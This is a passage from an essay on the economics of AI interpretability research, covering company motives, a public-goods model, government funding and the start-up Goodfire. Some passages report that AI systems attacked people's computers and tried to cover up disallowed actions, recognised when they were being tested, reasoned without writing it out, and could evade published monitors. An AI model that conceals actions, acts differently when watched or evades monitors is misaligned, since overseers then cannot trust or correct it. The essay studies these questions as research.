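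Amodei presents the commercial aim partly as a way to push rivals to do safety research. If they respond, Anthropic's advantage shrinks but more safety research gets done, which would satisfy someone who cared mainly about safety. If they don't, Anthropic gets the advantage. The strategy makes sense for someone who cares mainly about safety or mainly about commercial success, so the passage can't show which matters more to Amodei. Either way, Anthropic can have a unique advantage only if it holds back something that works on Claude, and it has done so.

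His policy proposals also suit the company. He opposes requiring interpretability tests for now, because the methods are too immature for lawmakers to know what to ask for. Instead, he wants developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, so that companies can learn from each other and the public can see which ones are behaving more responsibly. Anthropic had suggested similar disclosure rules to a California task force, and SB 53 later required much of what it suggested, though without singling out interpretability. Such rules improve the reputation of companies that already use interpretability, and Anthropic has one of the largest interpretability teams. He also favours export controls on chips to China, which would give democracies time to make interpretability work before AI becomes very powerful and would hold back some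 of Anthropic's competitors.

Fortune (2026) made the same observation about a later essay by Amodei, in which his remedies matched Anthropic's brand, but added that this doesn't make him insincere. The match would be expected either way. People who found a company on a belief usually build its brand on that belief, and a founder who had picked the belief for its market value would also have hired the team and written the essay. But such a founder might have waited until there was a market. By Amodei's account, he and his co-founders made interpretability a central part of Anthropic from the start, and their early results on language models date from 2021, well before there were customers to impress with it.

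### Telling concern from publicity

Observers could try to separate the motives by looking at what a company does when concern and publicity point in different directions.

One test of a company's sincerity is whether it publishes findings that embarrass it. DeepMind has done so about its own SAEs, and Anthropic about Claude's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. These admissions are some evidence of sincerity, since a company that cared only about its image would have kept them quiet. But admitting modest faults can improve the image of a company that wants to look candid, and the company chooses which faults to admit. If the reports about DeepMind's publication rules are right, it has blocked papers that made Gemini look bad, so the embarrassing papers it publishes are those that passed its vetting.

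A company that releases an interpretability tool can't choose which of its model's faults become public, because users may find some that it didn't know about. DeepMind accepted this risk for Gemma when it published SAEs for studying jailbreaks and refusals in its chat models. The risk is modest, since fewer businesses depend on Gemma than on Gemini, but Anthropic has taken less of it because it has released no tools for its own models.

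How much a company publicises a release is weak evidence of its sincerity. Tools help nobody unless people know about them, so a sincere team would publicise its work as much as one seeking credit. The content of the announcement can be better evidence. DeepMind's post for researchers, with its practical advice and its admission about priorities, looks more like an effort to be useful than its public announcement does.

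Maintenance after a release is more informative about motives, because it gets little press coverage. Anthropic's collaborators kept improving its library after the release, and its staff spent time teaching other groups the method, which a desire for publicity doesn't explain well. DeepMind replaced its first suite with a better one, but has left SAEs for Gemma 4 to an independent contributor. Maintenance doesn't prove concern for safety, though, since a company would also maintain its tools if it wanted better ones for itself or more users for its models.

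A company can also show concern for safety by sharing a method that still gives it an advantage over rivals. Anthropic published natural language autoencoders about three months after it launched Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it had audited with them. This gave rivals the training code for a tool that Anthropic considered good enough for its own safety assessments. A company trying to keep its advantage would normally have waited longer. Anthropic may have judged that the method had little commercial value or that others would soon find it. Even so, this is the best evidence among the releases that concern for safety, or at least an interest in other people's progress, affected a decision.

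### The team and the people who approve its budget

Companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind don't have motives in the way a person does. The interpretability team signed DeepMind's announcement, which states the aims of researchers who mostly chose the subject because they worry about AI. There is little reason to doubt their sincerity, even though a well-known release also helps their careers. The executives who approve the team's computing budget may have different reasons, or may hardly think about the release.

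A company that doesn't care much about safety can still release safety tools because its researchers do care about it. Suppose a company gives its interpretability team a budget of 20 units because it wants help with debugging and doesn't want the researchers to leave. If debugging takes 14 units, the team can spend the other 6 on what it thinks does the most good, such as tools for outsiders, provided the executives don't object. This arrangement works while the tools reveal nothing valuable, and it ends when the company cuts the budget to 14.

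Staff and funders have less room to differ in this way at publicly funded developers. An interviewee at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that the library releases whatever it is allowed to, because the government pays for it. A team at Google has no comparable obligation, and has to persuade someone each time, or at least avoid a refusal.

The gap is probably smaller at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for interpretability and helped make it central to the company. Some gap remains because Amodei, unlike a researcher on the team, has to weigh rivals' progress on safety against the unique advantage he has told them he is seeking. At DeepMind, executives reportedly decided to restrict papers that could help rivals, which shows that they put the product first when openness threatens it.

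The interpretability releases have not forced that choice, so they have not yet seriously tested the executives' own concern for safety. Each release used computing power and staff time that a large company could spare, and none let outsiders inspect its main product. A website where outsiders could trace Claude's or Gemini's answers would be a harder test, because the company would have to accept whatever users found.

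## What the releases show about underinvestment

An optimist can argue from the releases that interpretability has no underinvestment problem, because companies already pay for the research and give the results to everyone. A pessimist can argue from the same releases that companies give away only what is worth little to them, so nobody pays for the research that outsiders need most. Both arguments get some of the facts right, but each contains a faulty step.

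### Where the two arguments go wrong

Open releases show that developers spend something on shared interpretability tools, but not that they spend enough. Kealey missed this distinction when he took corporate science as proof against the underinvestment argument, and optimists about the releases miss it too. DeepMind trained tools for every layer of Gemma 3, so somebody there must have thought the suite was worth its cost, but we can't infer anything from that decision about the next project on the team's list.

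Recruits, outside help and reputation may compensate a company for the benefits it can't charge for. But to prevent underinvestment, these returns would have to be about as large as what outsiders gain, and nothing ensures that they are. For example, DeepMind earns a little credit when a student downloads Gemma Scope 2. If the student's work eventually helps somebody catch a deceptive model, many people benefit, but DeepMind's credit hardly changes.

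Companies may value the interpretability tools they release, although pessimists conclude otherwise because the tools work on open models. Whether a company releases a tool depends on what it would lose by sharing it, and it may lose very little by sharing one it uses every day. Anthropic published natural language autoencoders (NLAs) after relying on them in its own audits, and DeepMind used a great deal of computing power on Gemma Scope.

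The pessimist's argument also requires outsiders to highly value tools that the company doesn't. But a tool may be of little use to either. If SAEs do no better than simple probes, outsiders lose little when a company trains fewer. Some research also benefits outsiders without being released. If Anthropic spends heavily on tools for Claude and they make Claude safer, its customers benefit.

Both arguments depend on what additional research would be worth to people outside the company. A small model shows why releases can't reveal that.

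### Five firms and a shared pool of research

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, five AI firms publish all their interpretability research, creating a pool of X units that anyone can use. Each unit costs 1 to produce. Each firm values the pool at 20 ln X, and everyone outside the five firms together values it at 100 ln X. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as X grows, so each unit adds less value than the one before.

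When the pool contains X units, one more is worth about 20/X to a firm. A firm pays for another unit as long as this is more than 1, and society as a whole should go on until the gains of all five firms and the outsiders together fall to 1:

$$\frac{20}{X}=1 \;\Rightarrow\; X=20 \qquad\qquad \frac{5\times 20+100}{X}=1 \;\Rightarrow\; X=200$$

Although the firms keep none of their research secret, they stop at a combined 20 units of it, perhaps 4 each, when 200 would be best.

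Now suppose that a firm earns a private reward of 0.5 for each unit it releases, because strong researchers join it instead of a rival. The rival loses the same amount, so the reward adds nothing to society's total and 200 units are still best. But the firm's net cost per unit is now only 0.5, so it keeps releasing units until 20/X equals 0.5, which happens at 40 units.

| Reward per released unit | Units of research | Value to everyone, minus the cost of research |
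|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 579 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 698 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 860 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 798 |

The reward of 0.5 supplies only 20 of the 180 missing units of research, but it recovers about 42 percent of the missing value because the first units are the most valuable. Each firm's payoff also rises from 55.9 to 65.8, even though it funds 8 units instead of 4, because competition for recruits pushes all five firms into research that benefits them all. Stronger competition would eventually be harmful, and at a reward of 0.95 the firms do twice as much research as they should. Generous releases can therefore occur when firms do too little research, the right amount or too much.

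The firms' behaviour also doesn't depend on how much outsiders stand to gain. The best amount of research would be 100 units if outsiders valued it at nothing, and 1,100 if they valued it at 1,000 ln X. Firms with a reward of 0.5 would produce 40 units in both cases, so an observer who watched only the firms could not tell the two cases apart.

Research spending can also mislead an observer, because secrecy can make underinvestment look cured. If the five firms kept their research secret, each would pay for 20 units of its own, and total spending would be 100, five times what they spend when they share everything and earn no reward. But they would be paying for much the same 20 units five times, and the value after costs would be about 200 instead of 579, even if secrecy had no other drawbacks. Bostrom lists less duplication of effort among the benefits of giving up trade secrets.

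### Public benefits that come with private ones

The reward in the model makes released research an impure public good. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed such goods in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984), which considered activities that produce a shared benefit and a private one together. A flu vaccination, for example, protects both the person who gets it and the people they would have infected. Anyone can use DeepMind's files, but only DeepMind gets the reputation for having made them.

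With a pure public good, each contributor has a reason to give less when others give more. Cornes and Sandler showed that this can reverse if contributors also get a private benefit that becomes more valuable as the shared benefit grows. For example, a reputation for good attribution graphs is worth more to a researcher when many laboratories use them. This could help explain why five organisations divided up the testing of transcoders in 2025, when each could have waited for the others to do it.

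Private benefits also affect which research a firm chooses. Suppose two projects would each cost a firm 10 and be worth 5 to its own engineers. The first, a website that draws attractive graphs, would bring in another 6 through recruits and reputation and be worth 20 to outsiders. The second, a slow study of why a popular method fails, would bring in another 1 and be worth 60 to outsiders. The firm builds the website because its return of 11 exceeds the cost, and drops the study because its return would be only 6. It spends as much on safety research as a firm that chose the study, and its record may look more impressive.

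Companies sometimes publish unglamorous work, as DeepMind did when it reported disappointing results with SAEs. But DeepMind needed those results to plan its own research, so the study was worth more to it than the 5 in the example. Companies are more likely to neglect projects that help outsiders check their claims, because those projects bring them little of either kind of benefit.

### Whether public money adds anything

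Governments could fund the missing research, but firms might then spend less. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows when this happens. If a government taxes only people who already contribute to a public good, takes no more from anyone than that person was giving, and spends the money on the same good, contributors cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax, so the total doesn't change. If some of the tax falls on people who were not contributing, the total rises, but by less than the government spends.

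In the model without rewards, government-funded research fully displaces the firms' own research no matter who pays the tax, because a firm's willingness to pay for research doesn't depend on its wealth. If the government adds 10 units, the firms cut theirs from 20 to 10. A government that wanted 200 units would have to pay for all of them.

In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), James Andreoni assumed that people also get something from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. Someone else's contribution can't replace that, so public spending only partly displaces private giving. Firms similarly get credit for their own releases. If a firm producing x units gets credit worth 4 ln x instead of a fixed 0.5 per unit, the firms again produce 40 units in total with no public money. When the government adds 10, they cut their own output to 35.6. The total rises to 45.6,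 so the firms' cuts offset 44 percent of the public spending.

This depends on the shape of the reward. If the firms earned a fixed 0.5 for every unit, they would still stop at a total of 40, and the 10 public units would replace 10 of theirs. In a laboratory experiment Andreoni published in 1993, players whose money was partly taxed into a common pool reduced their voluntary contributions by about 71 percent of the tax. Those players were students playing for small sums, and AI companies may respond quite differently.

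Displacement also requires public money to pay for what firms would otherwise have funded. The main American example of public funding is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared system for examining large models, for which the National Science Foundation awarded $9 million in 2024. No AI company offered outsiders that kind of access to its own main model, so there was little for the grant to displace. The grant may even make company releases more useful, since a university group must be able to run a 27-billion-parameter model to use the SAEs for it.

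If a government programme trained SAEs for the next Gemma, DeepMind might well leave the job to it, and most of the public money would then save Google an expense.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders see only the artifacts that companies release, so visible research can shrink while total research grows. Suppose a team finishes 20 projects in one year and can release 10 of them. The next year it finishes 30 but can release only 6, because more of the projects concern the company's own products. Its public output has fallen by 40 percent, although it has finished 50 percent more projects.

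This makes counts of papers hard to interpret. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, reviewed everything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 and found 61 papers relevant to developing AI safely. Of these, 24 (about 39 percent) were about improving human feedback, and mechanistic interpretability came next in the list of areas. Even if there had been 24 interpretability papers too, the three companies together would have published fewer than one a month.

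Zach Stein-Perlman shared the study in a forum post, *IAPS* (2024), which repeats its list of areas that companies neglect and are unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue. The list contains multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave), but not interpretability. Stein-Perlman thought counting papers was a crude way to measure a laboratory's contribution, since it ignores quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. By that measure, Gemma Scope would count as a single paper, the same as a short theoretical note.

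The count is also unreliable. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team, one of Stein-Perlman's readers, checked the data for his field and found that about half of his team's output from the period was missing. IAPS had already corrected an earlier version of the study after errors in its code excluded relevant papers. A count that misses this much published work is a poor measure of teams that don't publish openly.

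Other counts have different weaknesses. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, written by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It relies on the IAPS researchers' work for papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, so it may share some of that work's gaps. It also studies safety and reliability research as a whole, which is much broader than interpretability.

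In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used blog posts to estimate safety's share of three companies' output. He found a declining trend for Anthropic, but he warned that a post means something different at each company and that a better study would weight each item by the effort behind it. The share could also fall while Anthropic's safety research grew, if the company published more posts about products as it sold more of them.

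Companies do not routinely publish what they spend on interpretability or how many people work on it. In December 2025, eight people signed the DeepMind interpretability team's account of its strategy, which suggests the team is small by Google's standards. If each cost $2 million a year in pay and computing power, which is a guess, the group would cost $16 million a year.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in 2026, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and then announced that more than 100 others would follow. It also delayed training its next frontier model from November to January. These figures don't show how many of the people work on interpretability, but a company that moves so many at once has decided either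 that it had been spending too little on safety or that the need had suddenly grown. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

A more useful figure would be the number of projects that interpretability teams proposed but could not get funded, along with the teams' own estimates of who would have benefited. Companies must have something like this in their planning documents, but nobody outside has seen it. Papers and staff numbers are poor substitutes because they describe only the research that companies funded.

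### Spillovers to rivals

In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer directly studied how firms respond when rivals use their research. They used data on about 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015, and on the patents that cited those papers. They counted a citation in a company's own patent as the company using its research, and a citation in a rival's patent as a spillover.

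Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it in theirs. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer conclude that the private return on corporate science depends on the balance between these two effects.

In the model, this adds to the cost of releasing. If each released unit earns a firm 0.5 in recruits but loses it 0.25 because rivals build better products, the unit's net cost to the firm is 0.75. The firms then stop at about 27 units instead of 40.

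SAEs for Gemma should be mostly safe from this effect, but competitors can adopt methods more easily. DeepMind adopted cross-layer transcoders from Anthropic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's change of strategy, Neel Nanda begins with Anthropic research that influenced him, on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. One company's published research helped to change what a competitor worked on. Anthropic has so far continued to publish its methods, which suggests that it minds this less than the companies in the study seem to have.

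The study is a limited guide to AI companies. Its period ended before language models became products, and AI developers often use ideas without patenting anything, so patent data would miss most of the spillovers between them. The study also measures research by publications, so a company that responds to its rivals by doing less research looks the same as one that does just as much but keeps more of it secret. Society loses in both cases, but by different amounts.

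The release rule predicts that as interpretability tools improve, companies will make more of them and share fewer. According to the study, however, rivals' use of published methods also discourages the research itself, so total research could rise or fall.

### The turn to near-term work

On 1 December 2025, less than three weeks before releasing Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's interpretability team described its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team writes that over the past year it had moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models. It now tries to solve particular problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, chooses problems it is better placed to solve than others are, and checks its progress with experiments.

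Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main subjects include catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

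The releases fit Nelson and Arrow's expectation that firms would neglect basic research most. A full account of how language models work would help every regulator and every developer, including Anthropic's competitors, whereas a monitor that catches Claude trying to hide something helps Anthropic first.

But teams also abandon long-term projects because they aren't working or something more urgent has come up, and a team that cared only about the public benefit would do the same. DeepMind's change followed its discouraging tests of SAEs. Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" when they did so.

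Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning will miss more, and tools that read activations will become more valuable.

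What other researchers do next may help to distinguish between the explanations. If companies left basic interpretability only because most of its benefits go to others, universities and charities should still find it worth funding. If they left because the approach was failing, outsiders should lose interest too. The early signs are mixed. Goodfire, which has to earn money eventually, has put considerable effort into basic research on what single neurons mean, and interpretability is the largest category of safety research at the main machine-learning conferences. But DeepMind's researchers suspected that the field was working too much on SAEs, and academics may favor interpretability because free tools make it convenient.

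Near-term work is also harder to release. Outsiders couldn't run a monitor built for Claude, and publishing its details might help someone train a model that evades it. Anthropic could therefore spend more on interpretability while releasing fewer tools, and anyone relying on the public record would think it was cutting back.

Anthropic has kept releasing small tools during the change. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme and improves on Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, but some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average.

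The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate table to each cluster. It then combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the finished lenses and a Neuronpedia demonstration that runs on a Qwen model. The finished lens is one table per layer, far smaller than a suite of SAEs with hundreds of thousands of features each. If this pattern continues, companies will release methods and small examples, and large suites will need funding from others.

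### Goodfire as a business

The underinvestment argument assumes that those who fund research can't capture much of its value to others. Goodfire is trying to build a company on the opposite assumption. It raised $7 million in August 2024 to develop tools for finding faults in AI models (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*), and $50 million in a second round in 2025. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* put its value at $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, among the investors.

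The three rounds total $207 million, 23 times the National Science Foundation's grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric. But that money came from investors, not customers. A valuation reflects what investors hope to earn, and start-ups with large valuations sometimes never make a profit.

OpenAI has also shown interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A Chinese account of this report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. They reached no agreement, partly because Goodfire's managers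 thought the startup might do better in the long run by staying independent and selling to several developers.

These details come from unnamed sources, and Goodfire benefits from the story that it turned down $5 billion. But the reasoning makes economic sense, because in the model a supplier owned by one firm can earn at most what its research is worth to that firm, while an independent supplier can collect from all five.

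Goodfire's openness may have helped to attract OpenAI, but Sam Altman may instead have heard about its work from former colleagues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, whose essay on neurons Goodfire published in October. Cammarata had once worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's talks with Goodfire began months before the essay appeared.

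Potential customers and specialists may also value such research differently. *I Can See Everything*, a post on the blog thezvi, collected reactions to the essay. Some OpenAI employees saw it as a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. If buyers can't judge the quality of the research, a supplier may earn more from dramatic findings than from reliable ones.

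On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership in which Goodfire will send researchers to work inside the company, alongside three other organisations that will assess its models. They will monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connected these assessments with its commitments under the White House accord. That gives a developer a reason to pay for interpretability, though it rewards internal work more than public releases.

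OpenAI was also under legal pressure. In the same week, California sued it over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. A company that has to pay for the harm its models do to others has more reason to fund tools that prevent it. Lawsuits could therefore reduce underinvestment without subsidies, at least for research that prevents harms a court can trace to one company. They do less to encourage basic research that might help another developer ten years later.

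Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the arrangement, calling Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and objecting that OpenAI can control much of what the assessors see. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is fair if Goodfire is supposed to be an auditor. The work the companies describe is closer to that of a contractor helping OpenAI debug its models. In that case the criticism matters less, but the public shouldn't treat Goodfire's involvement as an independent check.

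Capturing returns does not solve the whole problem either. Suppose that in the model a single supplier did all the research and could charge each of the five firms what it was worth to them. The supplier would stop when 100/X fell to 1, at 100 units, compared with the 40 units the firms produce with a reward of 0.5. But it could charge full price only by keeping the research from people who don't pay. If outsiders got nothing, the total value after costs would be about 360, compared with 698 when the firms publish all 40 of their units.

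A supplier that published some of its research would fall in between. Goodfire has said it will publish some of what it learns at OpenAI as the work progresses, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. How much outsiders gain will depend on which findings Goodfire can publish without giving away what it sells.
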